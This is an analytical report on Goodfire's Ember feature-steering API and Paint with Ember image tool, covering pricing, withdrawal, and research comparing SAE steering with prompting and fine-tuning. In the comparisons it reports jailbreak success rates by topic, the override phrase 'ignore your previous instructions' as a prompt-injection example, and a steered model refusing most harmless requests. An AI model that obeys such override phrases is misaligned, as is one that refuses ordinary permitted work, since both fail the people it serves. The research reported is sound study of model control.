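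Ember charged for each token customers sent or received. During the closed test before launch, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* put the price per million tokens at $0.18 for the smaller model and $0.88 for the larger. By August 2025, Contrary Research listed $0.35 and $1.90, about twice as much.

The chip company Cerebras sold access to the same two Llama models without steering. In August 2025, Cerebras' *Exploration Tier Details* listed the larger model at $0.85 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and the smaller one at $0.10 per million for either. Ember's customers paid $0.70 to $1.05 more per million tokens for the larger model, and 3.5 times the Cerebras price for the smaller. The difference roughly measures what Goodfire could charge for the interpretability tools alone, though other hosts had different prices.

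Goodfire also limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute across all of Ember's functions, while Cerebras allowed 300,000. Auto Steer and the tool that wrote conditions from a description had a separate limit of 30 requests a minute, while simple feature searches could run at 1,000 a minute. Contrary Research takes the limits as a sign that computing costs constrained the service. Assuming a typical chatbot exchange uses 1,000 tokens, the token limit allowed each organisation 50 exchanges a minute. That was enough for a research project or a prototype, but a large retailer's customer service could exceed it in normal use.

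Together, the price and the cap give the most that a customer on standard terms could spend. An organisation that used the larger model at the cap, day and night for 30 days, would consume

$$50{,}000 \times 60 \times 24 \times 30 = 2.16 \text{ billion tokens}$$

At $1.90 per million tokens, this comes to $4,104 a month, or roughly $50,000 a year. Goodfire would have needed about 200 such customers to earn $10 million a year. That is not an extravagant target for a company with just over 40 staff in early 2026, since it works out to about $250,000 per employee.

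The calculation uses list prices, with no free credits or negotiated limits, and counts revenue before the cost of running the models. It also assumes constant use at the cap, which is very generous. Few organisations need the same volume at night as during the day. One that averaged a tenth of the cap would pay about $410 a month, so Goodfire would need about 2,000 such customers. On the smaller model, even a customer always at the cap would pay only $756 a month. Goodfire could have raised the cap for large customers, and perhaps did in private contracts. But on its public terms, Ember would have needed hundreds of very heavy users or thousands of moderate ones to become a substantial business.

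Ember's reported growth probably did not solve this problem. In August 2025 Contrary Research wrote that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month and that hundreds of researchers were using it. It did not give the number of tokens, which makes the growth rate hard to interpret. A service that began with one billion tokens a month and tripled every month would, within six months, pass the 432 billion that two hundred customers would use at the cap. Goodfire closed the interface about six months after Contrary Research's report, by which time continued growth at the reported rate would have multiplied its traffic several hundredfold. Most likely, the volume was very small to begin with, the growth soon slowed, or much of the traffic earned nothing.

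Many users seem to have paid little or nothing. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's API at a November 2024 hackathon. Goodfire ran such events with the non-profit Apart Research, and organisers commonly arrange free access for participants, although the terms in this case are not public. Even if 300 researchers each paid to run ten million tokens a month through the larger model, Goodfire would collect only $5,700 a month in total. Contrary Research also mentions that several developers of leading AI models used Ember in their internal evaluations. They could have been much larger customers, but they are not named in the profile.

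### The withdrawal

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its old sales piece stating that its SAE demo interface and API "have been deprecated". Goodfire gave no reason in the notice. It still uses the name Ember, now for a platform that it deploys with selected partners.

The best evidence of the reason for the withdrawal is an interview published the same month, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said that the steering in the company's first API "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning. The company had therefore gone back to research on better ways to control models. Deng was answering a question about how Goodfire chooses its projects, so the connection to the withdrawal is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because Goodfire's sales argument fifteen months earlier, in November 2024, had centred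 on how steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning.

Deng also said that Goodfire wanted steering to be useful for more than style. Changing how a model reasons about law, for example, would take much more sophisticated edits and new learning algorithms. Discussing the commercial use of steering more than a year after Ember went on the market, Deng described fast adaptation of models as clearly valuable but said "it's not clear what the product is at the end of the day".

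Other causes probably contributed, although Goodfire has not confirmed any of them. The economics of Ember's pricing were poor. The company was also losing interest in the method, and its founders told The Cognitive Revolution about a shift away from SAEs. Ember's two models were also getting old. Goodfire had argued for steering in its 2024 sales piece by observing that customers preferred changing prompts and moving quickly to newer models over investing in fine-tuning. But this preference was bad for Ember, because every new model needed a new SAE, new labels and a new safety filter before anyone could steer it. Ember could not steer the strongest closed models at all, because their owners don't let outsiders edit the models' internals.

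Goodfire continued to work on steering. In the same Latent Space interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, while it searched a large codebase for a bug. Within seconds, the model was describing the code in Gen Z slang, and it could still use its software tools. Bissell called this a hastily made demo and said the features Goodfire was developing with partners were mostly under confidentiality agreements. The company's next public product, Silico, was built around training models instead of steering them. Outsiders can still test the kind of steering that Ember sold because Goodfire released the SAEs.

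## Feature steering tested against prompting and fine-tuning

A company that wants its chatbot to behave differently can write an instruction, which takes minutes, or fine-tune the model on examples, which takes longer but is routine for many software teams. Steering is worth paying for only if it does something these methods can't or does the same things better. Researchers outside Goodfire published a large comparison of the three approaches in January 2025, the month after Ember's launch. In most tests since then, a well-written prompt has beaten steering, and SAE features have been among the weaker ways to steer.

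### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared twelve ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers. They studied two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. The model then answered everyday instructions that were mostly unrelated to the concept.

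Another language model judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets 2, 0 and 2, so it scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. An answer that handles the question well and mentions the bridge a little awkwardly gets 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions per concept, then scored the best one on five other instructions.

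A language model wrote the prompts, one for each concept. The fine-tuning methods were full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights; LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small set of extra ones; and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the model's internal activity. The simplest steering method, difference in means, averages the model's activity over examples that contain the concept and subtracts the average over examples that don't. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns a single direction used both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. The table gives the main results, averaged over the two layers of each model.

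| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On average, SAE steering scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. It also scored lower than difference in means, whose example data cost less than one cent per concept. Features did better than a similar method in most of Templeton and colleagues' hand-picked cases, but that method had only one or two examples, while Wu and colleagues supplied 144.

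The test put SAEs at a disadvantage in one respect, because software had written the feature labels, which often described single words instead of broader ideas. A mislabelled feature scores badly however well it steers. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the result. They tried to correct for it by picking the feature that best detected each concept in their examples. The steering scores fell slightly, so a feature that recognises a concept well isn't necessarily good at producing it.

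A more serious doubt is whether the task resembles anything a customer would buy, since few businesses want a model that mentions baseball in every answer. They want a certain personality or tone. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers personality and sentiment at three levels of detail. At the broadest level on Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method scored 2.94, about the same as prompting. At the most detailed level, it fell to 1.72, and difference in means, another steering method, fell from 2.76 to 0.07. Prompting stayed around 3.0 at all three levels. Steering may therefore be good enough to make a model cheerful, but a brand voice is usually much more specific.

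SAEs also did poorly at detection, the other half of AxBench. Given one passage that contained a concept and one that didn't, the labelled SAE feature scored the passage with the concept higher about 70% of the time, against 94% for an ordinary linear probe. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes trained on raw activity were also better than SAE-based ones at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts, and then gave SAE research a lower priority. Deng told Latent Space that Goodfire had seen the same pattern in many cases, including hallucinations and harmful intent, though not in all.

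### The price of more refusals

Some customers might accept a worse chatbot if it were safer. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues measured how much worse a model gets when steering for safety is always on in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). To find a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, they asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. It refused, and fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They amplified candidates from this set on 250 test questions and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently. For comparison, they wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to consider safety before answering.

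| Measure | No change | System prompt | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

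The feature clearly made the model refuse more, including when attackers used tricks that got past its ordinary training. At the higher setting, though, the model also refused two thirds of the harmless requests in the same Wild Guard collection, many of which were worded to look suspicious. Its score on a general knowledge test fell to 36%, where guessing gives 25%.

The steered model's benchmark scores fell because it got more questions wrong in every subject area, and it chose option C far more often than the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers. When they amplified an unrelated feature for Western philosophy, accuracy also fell, in some cases by more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from steering in general rather than from a trade-off between safety and ability.

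O'Brien and colleagues repeated the refusal test on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models Goodfire offered through Ember. Steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80%, but lowered scores on general knowledge from 68% to 59% and on mathematics from 79% to 61%. The SAEs they used were not Goodfire's, and the one for Phi-3 Mini had only 24,576 features. They point out that a larger SAE might contain a narrower refusal feature that does less damage to other abilities.

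### Finding a usable strength

In the Eiffel Tower reproduction of Golden Gate Claude, also on Llama 3.1 8B, no single steering strength suited two different prompts, which makes a strength slider harder to sell than it looks. The chosen feature's activation had never exceeded 4.77 in the text used to study it. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When the model was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8 but worked at 11.

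In a systematic search, the best steering strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activations, or roughly twice the feature's observed maximum. At that strength, the steered model scored 0.44 over 400 prompts on an AxBench-style scale, while the unsteered model scored 1.67 with a short instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. Holding the feature at a fixed value instead of adding to it made the model mention the tower more often, and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was barely better than steering one.

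A developer using Ember would have had to do the same search for each feature, probably with fewer test prompts. Goodfire's Auto Steer could suggest a strength, but the developer would still have needed to check it on the kinds of questions their users ask.

### A challenge from Atticus Geiger

In an undated talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger argued that the most important task for steering research was to "establish a setting where steering is a good idea". He did not think anyone had found one yet. Geiger co-authored AxBench, which lists him at a research group called Pr(AI)²R. By February 2026 Deng was naming "Atticus" as one of Goodfire's steering experts, so the company appears to have hired Geiger. His view of steering may have changed since the talk.

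Geiger was even more critical of SAEs, predicting that they would basically never supply features for critical systems. Anyone who can say exactly what a feature should do can also collect examples of it, and those examples are enough to train a better probe or steering direction. This is a strong argument against selling a catalogue of ready-made features, and the AxBench scores support it. SAEs could still be useful where nobody knows in advance what to look for, as in scientific discovery, but customers who buy customisation usually know what they want.

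### Better features

Sellers can answer that AxBench tested badly chosen features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that choosing features by their effect on the model's output, instead of by the text that activates them, nearly tripled SAE scores on AxBench. With that improvement, SAEs would still score at most about 0.57 on Gemma-2-9B, roughly half the score for a prompt.

Jørgensen and Hansen went further and replaced the automatic labels. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag what they post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features active on posts with a given tag. They then chose a separate steering strength for each feature. In several subject areas, steering scored about as well as LoRA on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler, and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature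 steering controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

Their pipeline also keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags. This is reasonable for testing whether good features exist, but a customer with a particular request may find that none matches it. Choosing several features at once is also difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that random subsets of the top-ranked features sometimes steered better than the highest-ranked ones. A seller who wants the best result therefore has to search and test for each request, which takes far more work than looking up a label.

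### Steering that imitates a prompt

The best recent results come from steering methods that don't use SAE features. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by recording what a prompt does inside a model. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activity from the other. The instruction changed the activity strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method learns where to push:

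$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. The middle part works like a probe, using the token's current activations to set the amount of steering, which can be zero. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones.

A version that does this at every layer scored 1.12 on AxBench's Gemma-2-9B test, just ahead of the prompt's 1.08, and 0.87 against 0.73 on the smaller model. Steering did less well than prompting on format instructions that a program can check, such as writing a set number of sections. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt alone reached 86% accuracy and the best steering method alone reached 72%. Combining prompting and steering worked best. Adding a single-layer version to the prompt raised accuracy from 86% to 93% on Gemma-2-9B, with almost no loss of coherence,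 and from 73% to 90% on Phi-3 Mini, with a small loss.

This is the most promising evidence for a steering product, because a customer could keep its prompt and pay for better compliance with it. But the method has to be trained separately for each behaviour, using a prompt that already works at least some of the time, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to picking a feature from a list.

AxBench also misses many side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also did more damage when all the side effects were weighted equally. On Gemma-2-2B, the all-layer method raised the concept score by 1.31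 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but cut relevance to the user's question by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also tested steering on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after training in English. On the smaller model, the prompt kept all of its improvement in overall score, the all-layer method kept 92%, and difference in means kept 46%. They left SAE steering out of this comparison because it had improved the English score by less than 0.1. An international company would have to test a steering edit in every language it serves.

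### Switching steering on only when needed

If constant steering makes a model worse at mathematics, one remedy is to turn it off during mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues propose using a classifier to determine when to steer, and Ember's conditional edits already allowed this. With a reliable classifier, ordinary users would not notice the loss in performance.

The classifier then provides most of the protection, which weakens the seller's case for steering. Once software has identified a request as an attack, the operator can return a fixed refusal, which is cheaper and more predictable than a steered answer. Steering helps mainly in borderline cases, where the operator wants the model to answer but more cautiously, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it there. Switching steering on only for certain requests also suits safety better than customisation, because a brand voice has to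 be present in every answer.

### Many settings at once

Geiger suggested that steering might work better when a company has a thousand requirements to fit into one prompt. Moving some of them into steering could leave the model "more room to think". Goodfire's 2024 proposal to adjust features for ten kinds of customer is a smaller version of the same idea.

Instructions in a very long list may interfere with one another, but steering edits do too. AxBench and the tests by Yang and colleagues steer towards one concept at a time, so they can't show which kind of interference is worse. Good results on twenty simultaneous settings would give a seller a much better argument than any of the published comparisons does. Surprisingly, Goodfire did not publish such a test while it was selling Ember.

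### Users who try to override the setting

A user can sometimes override a model's prompt by typing "ignore your previous instructions". Heyman and Vandeputte cite this weakness, called prompt injection, as a reason to prefer steering. The user can't remove a steering edit by typing, since the software reapplies it at every token.

The refusal study is the closest test of this, and its results are mixed. Steering blocked far more single adversarial requests than the system prompt did, but it also refused many more harmless ones. In multi-turn attacks, where the attacker leads the model towards the forbidden content step by step, the system prompt did slightly better on average and left general knowledge almost intact. The results of these attacks varied widely by topic. Attacks asking about Molotov cocktails succeeded 97% of the time with the system prompt and 45% with the stronger steering,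 while those asking about malware succeeded 8% and 40% of the time, respectively. A cautious buyer might reasonably use both, but would have no grounds for expecting steering to block every attack.

### The trillion-parameter demonstration

Bissell demonstrated steering Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, to use Gen Z slang, which counters the complaint that steering works only on small models. Goodfire ran the model on its own servers, using what Bissell thought were eight high-end chips, and changed the slang feature at several layers. Bissell also mentioned features for conciseness and choice of programming language, which are closer to what a business would use.

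This is impressive engineering, but it provides little evidence about whether steering works better than prompting. Anyone can prompt Kimi K2 to use slang, and Bissell did not compare prompting with steering or measure whether the slang affected the search for the bug. One of the hosts, Vibhu Sapra, wondered aloud how real-time editing would be used in production.

In the same conversation, Bissell and Deng described steering as essentially equivalent to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its prompt. Their evidence was a paper by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, some of them at Goodfire. As Heyman and Vandeputte summarise it, both methods change how strongly the model believes that an underlying concept applies. Bissell said one can almost write a formula for converting between the two, and that steering experiments can predict how many examples of bad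 behaviour an attacker would need to put in a prompt to jailbreak a model.

This equivalence makes steering harder to sell, because a customer who can get the same effect from examples in a prompt has little reason to pay extra. It also weakens the claim about user override, since a user who adds enough contrary examples should be able to cancel a steering edit. But Deng said steering and prompting are formally equivalent only "in the limit", and Heyman and Vandeputte's recordings show that a prompt and a constant push act quite differently token by token. In practice, steering could still work better or worse than prompting on a given task.

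### Larger and newer models

AxBench and the 2026 comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Heyman and Vandeputte all used models released in 2024 or earlier, with at most 9 billion weights. The results may not apply to the far more capable models that companies now use.

Some evidence suggests that steering would do relatively worse on larger models. In AxBench, prompting improved by half from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, because the larger one follows instructions better, while SAE steering stayed the same. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that careful feature selection improved steering on all three models it tested, but by the smallest percentage on the largest.

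Large models may tolerate stronger edits. Claude 3 Sonnet could hold a conversation with a feature set to ten times its maximum, whereas the small Llama model began to break down at little more than twice the maximum. Anthropic's SAE for Claude also had over a thousand times as many features as the one for Phi-3 Mini, so each could be more specific. Even so, steering showed no clear advantage over prompting in Anthropic's own 2024 evaluation on Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison with fine-tuning is less settled because, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompts.

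### What a seller can charge

A customer will not pay much more for steering than it would cost to get the same behaviour from a prompt. Ember's premium over Cerebras on the larger Llama model was $1.05 per million tokens of input and $0.70 per million of output. For an exchange with 500 tokens of each, the extra cost in dollars was

$$500 \times \frac{1.05}{10^6} + 500 \times \frac{0.70}{10^6} = 0.000875$$

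At Cerebras's input price, the same money bought about 1,030 more tokens of instructions per exchange, or roughly two pages of text. The prompts that beat steering in these tests were generally much shorter, so Ember cost more than prompting, which usually worked better.

The premium would still have added only about $90 a month for a business using 100 million tokens. The larger expense was staff time spent finding features, choosing steering strengths and checking for side effects, which a discount on tokens would not have reduced. Goodfire could hardly raise its price while prompting was nearly free, and lowering it would have given customers little reason to switch.

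A seller could charge more for a measured improvement on a task where prompts fall short. If a bank must produce documents in an exact format, raising compliance from 86% to 93% halves the number it has to correct, which could be worth thousands of dollars a month. But the method behind this gain had to be trained for each behaviour and tested against the prompt it was meant to improve. It therefore makes more sense to price such work as a project, with the customer's own results as evidence, than to charge an extra dollar per million tokens for access to a list of features.

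## Paint with Ember: image control by features

A text prompt is a clumsy way to specify exactly where a pyramid should stand in a picture or how wide a lion should open its mouth. On 27 May 2025, five months after opening its text-steering interface, Goodfire released Paint with Ember, a website where users painted concepts onto a canvas and an image model drew the result. There is no sign that Goodfire ever charged for the tool, and it no longer runs.

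### How the tool divides up an image

Paint with Ember used Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, an openly available image generator with 3.5 billion weights. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains, normally guided by a text prompt. XL-Turbo needs only one to four steps, so the picture could change almost as fast as the user painted.

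Goodfire's launch post, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, explains that the tool works on one early block of the network, where the model determines the main contents of the foreground and background. At that point the image is a 16 by 16 grid. Each of the 256 cells has its own list of 1,280 numbers, much as each token in a language model has its own list of numbers.

Goodfire trained an SAE with 10,240 features on these lists. This type of SAE keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of cells and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising activation. Goodfire set the average at ten active features per cell, though the number varies between cells. It tried averages of up to 48, and ten gave the best results.

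An academic team, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), had already trained SAEs on the same block and three others in *One-Step is Enough*, using images that the model generated from 1.5 million captions. They concluded that this block handles composition, while two of the others handle details and style. On their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, they note that Goodfire also used their technique of previewing a feature by turning on that feature alone with an empty prompt and looking at the image the model generates.

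Goodfire showed three such previews of each feature to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote a label. The labels therefore describe what a feature produces. This makes them a better guide to steering than labels based on the passages that activate a feature, which is the usual method for text features.

### From features to factors

A single image can have hundreds of active features, far too many to paint with. Goodfire grouped them into *factors*, which the app called concepts. It used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates one large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones:

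$$P \approx S B$$

$P$ records how active each of the 10,240 features is in each of the 256 cells. Each column of $S$ gives one factor's strength in each cell, and each row of $B$ gives the weight of each feature in one factor. No entry can be negative, so a factor can only add features, not use one to cancel another. Features that tend to be active in the same cells end up in the same factor.

Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually divided an image into the parts a person would want to paint with. Three factors split one picture into parts that another AI model labeled "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". The software uses the same features for every image but computes new factors for each.

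Grouping features simplified the menu and also made it possible to paint things that required several features. Goodfire found no single feature for a cat's head, only narrower ones for things like cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around them. Painting with the right blend of these features produced a cat's head, but using only the strongest one in the blend produced a strange creature.

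### Painting a lion

At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, Bissell painted a pyramid in one corner of the canvas, added a wave and dragged the pyramid around, then erased the pyramid and painted a lion's face in its place. Each action changed numbers in $S$ or $B$.

| User's action | Change in the numbers |
|---|---|
| Paint a concept onto some cells | Set its strength in those cells of $S$ |
| Drag it | Move those strengths to other cells |
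| Erase it | Set those strengths to zero |
| Turn it up across the whole image | Multiply its whole column of $S$ |
| Change what the concept looks like | Change feature weights in its row of $B$ |

The SAE's decoder turns the edited tables back into activity that the model can use. For cell $p$, this is

$$x_p \approx b_d + \sum_k S_{pk} \sum_i B_{ki}\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b_d$ is the decoder's fixed offset, as in a text SAE. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lion concept has a weight of 0.6 on a lion-face feature and 0.3 on a mane feature. Painting a cell at strength 10 gives it 6 units of lion face and 3 of mane. Halving the mane's weight lowers it to 1.5 units in every lion cell painted at that strength. Halving the strength in one cell instead lowers both features there and leaves the other cells alone.

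The rest of the network then completes the picture, fitting the lion and the wave together. It could do this without a prompt. Goodfire tried letting users write any prompt, but the prompt sometimes conflicted with the painting and the results were hard to predict. In user tests, people enjoyed the tool more when the prompt controlled only the style, so Goodfire restricted it to that.

Bissell next painted a mouth-opening feature onto the lion. At low strength the mouth opened slightly, and at high strength the lion roared. Bissell also opened up the lion concept, turned down its main feature and turned up a more rat-like one. The face changed smoothly from lion towards rat. Removing the mane and adjusting other features made the lion look more like a tiger. A user could prompt for any of these pictures, but would have much less control over the stages in between.

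### When the strength is too high

Some of the combinations Bissell painted produced odd images along the way. Goodfire did not publish measurements of how image quality changed as users raised the strength, so the usable range is unclear. The painting app that Surkov and colleagues built uses a simpler edit, which makes the likely problem easier to see:

$$x'_p = x_p + \alpha\, m_p\, d_i$$

Here $m_p$ is 1 in the cells the user has painted and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the strength. As $\alpha$ grows, the added feature outweighs everything else in the cell, and the later layers produce the image from activations unlike any in the model's training.

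In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam gave a similar explanation for why weak steering did nothing in Goodfire's old text demo and strong steering produced gibberish. Models often arrange related concepts along a curve, such as a circle for the days of the week. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Goodfire now gets better results by steering along the curve.

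Balsam was talking about text, but Goodfire's later work on vision models suggests that images have the same problem. Goodfire found that a rabbit takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. In a video of a walking wolf, the corresponding activity moved with the animal. A single strength setting can't capture all of this, so turning up "wolf" may distort the animal instead of making it more wolf-like.

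Surkov and colleagues made the best measurements of this kind of editing. They generated pairs of images from the same random noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether a leopard or a bird stood on a rock. They then moved features from the leopard's part of one image into the bird's part of the other, at several strengths. They measured how much closer each result came to the requested description and how much it differed from the original image. The test covered nine kinds of edit, including changes of pose, material and background.

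Moving 40 to 640 SAE features at a time worked about as well as moving the raw activity of 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. Features therefore made the edits easier for a person to handle, but not noticeably better. The block that handles details was the most effective for adding, deleting or changing objects, and the style block was the most effective for changing colours and backgrounds. Goodfire's tool edited only the composition block, which probably limited its control over objects, colours and backgrounds.

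### What Goodfire found inside the model

Goodfire expected features this early in the network to be general, with later layers filling in the details. The model does seem to draw particular people this way, starting with a generic human face. But the SAE also found features for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. Goodfire attributes these features to how distinctive their subjects are, or how common they are in the training images.

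The features for actions are more interesting scientifically. Painting a "squaring up to fight" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. Another feature represents putting hands on the face in distress. Applying it to a monkey raised the monkey's own paws to its face instead of adding human hands, and applying it to a character from the video game Minecraft raised the character's block-shaped arms. This is good evidence that the model represents the gesture separately from the body that makes it, although Goodfire chose which examples to present and did not report how often the effect failed.

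Other features represent position. One was active only in the four corners of an image, and another only along the top edge. Position features caused two of the failures Goodfire acknowledged. Their previews and labels were often meaningless or misleading, because a position can't be drawn as an object. They also tended to dominate whole factors, which then appeared as stripes along the border. Goodfire removed the position features before computing the factors, and said this had no noticeable effect on the images.

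Goodfire also acknowledged that the SAE had split the cat's head into too many pieces, and said it was looking for better ways to group features. In an interview with Sequoia Capital soon after the release, Eric Ho admitted that although Goodfire could steer a model reasonably well in certain situations, it had not worked out how to make precise edits that produce a new, usable model without side effects. A failed edit in a painting app wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, so the app could be fun even though Goodfire had not solved this problem.

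### No known revenue

Goodfire opened Paint with Ember to the public. Contrary Research lists token prices for the two text models but none for this tool. The customers and partners Contrary Research names include a retailer, AI testers and scientific institutes, but no image company. There is no public record of any firm licensing the tool or of any revenue from it.

Goodfire also released the SAE openly on launch day, giving away the part that would have been hardest for a customer to build. The file is still on Goodfire's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but it seems to have attracted little interest. The counter beside it is in single digits, while the counters for the two Llama SAEs are each around 40 to 60.

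People who wanted to paint with features also had a free alternative, the academic team's demo, which offers more than 20,000 features across four blocks. The team's SAEs also worked, without retraining, on the full version of Stable Diffusion XL, which takes more steps to draw an image. This is a commercial advantage over text steering, where the features usually have to be found again for each new model, but it also let an image company get started without Goodfire.

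Large image companies may prefer to do such research themselves. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) used SAEs to study what diffusion models represent at different layers and steps. Ghadiyaram works at both Boston University and Runway, which sells AI tools for images and video. A company like Runway has full access to its own models, while an outside supplier would have to negotiate for it.

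The interactive demo has since closed, according to the write-up of Bissell's talk, which doesn't give the closing date. It may have closed in February 2026, when Goodfire announced the end of its SAE demo interface and API. Unlike Ember's text service, the painting tool had no published price, and no customers whose loss would explain the decision to close it.

### What Goodfire got out of it

The tool was useful as publicity. Ho called it a "really fun demo" on the Sequoia podcast, and Bissell used it on stage to show that interpretability could produce new kinds of software. Strad, a recent graduate who tried it and wrote about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, described such interfaces as one of the two main commercial uses in Bissell's talk. Goodfire had announced a $50 million funding round about six weeks before the release, so the finished tool came too late to help raise that money.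 It could have impressed later investors, but none is on record as citing it.

Paint with Ember probably also helped Goodfire recruit, though it is unknown whether anyone joined because of it. Bissell ended the talk by directing the audience to the demo, its technical post and Goodfire's jobs page. Ho told Sequoia Capital that the company was hiring scientists and engineers, and the tool was a good advertisement for jobs that combined science and engineering. The technical post's lead author, Nick Cammarata, had worked on some of interpretability's founding papers at OpenAI.

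Goodfire emphasised that the method worked beyond text. Its earlier work on the genome model Evo 2 had already shown that SAEs could find meaningful features outside language. Images suit this kind of demonstration because anyone can check the result at a glance, while checking an edit to a genome requires a biologist. The launch post suggested that scientists might one day "paint" molecules in a similar way. Two months later Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI, a materials science company, though there is no evidence that the tool led to the partnership.

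Paint with Ember did not lead to a line of image products. Goodfire listed it under "Applied Research", and none of the roughly 30 later titles on the same list, which runs to June 2026, is about generating images. By 2026 Balsam was calling steering "cheating" as a solution. Balsam's view, which fits Paint with Ember well, is that steering is excellent for proving that a feature causes a behaviour but doesn't repair the model that needed steering.

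### Boats, dragons and alignment

If Goodfire had sold the tool, most customers would have bought it for customisation, since users cared about where things went and how they looked. No one would have bought it for scientific knowledge or protection from harmful behaviour. A design studio might have bought it as a capability improvement if it produced usable layouts faster than prompting did, but Goodfire published no comparison of their speed.

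This differs from how Goodfire described its work at the time. Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 under the headline "Scaling Interpretability for Frontier Model Alignment". In the Sequoia interview, Ho spoke of auditing models for problematic behaviour and of a race to understand AI before it becomes superintelligent. The post about the painting tool uses boats, dragons and golden retrievers as examples, but it also argues that new ways to find a model's concepts without human labels will be essential for interpreting superintelligent systems.

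The argument has some merit, because an SAE that reveals unexpected features in an image model could help researchers improve the same method for models that matter more to safety. But a company mainly concerned with dangerous behaviour would probably not have chosen this project first. The project was also a substantial commitment for a small firm, since eight people wrote the post, including Ho, Balsam and Deng.

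A safety product for image models was possible with much the same technology. The developer of an image generator might pay to stop it from producing a film studio's characters or sexual images of real people. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) proposes an SAE-based method for erasing concepts from diffusion models. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano et al., 2026) found that steering features was a poor way to do this. Detecting the concept with the SAE and then replacing the activity involved removed it much more cleanly.

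## Customers who pay to read a model rather than steer it

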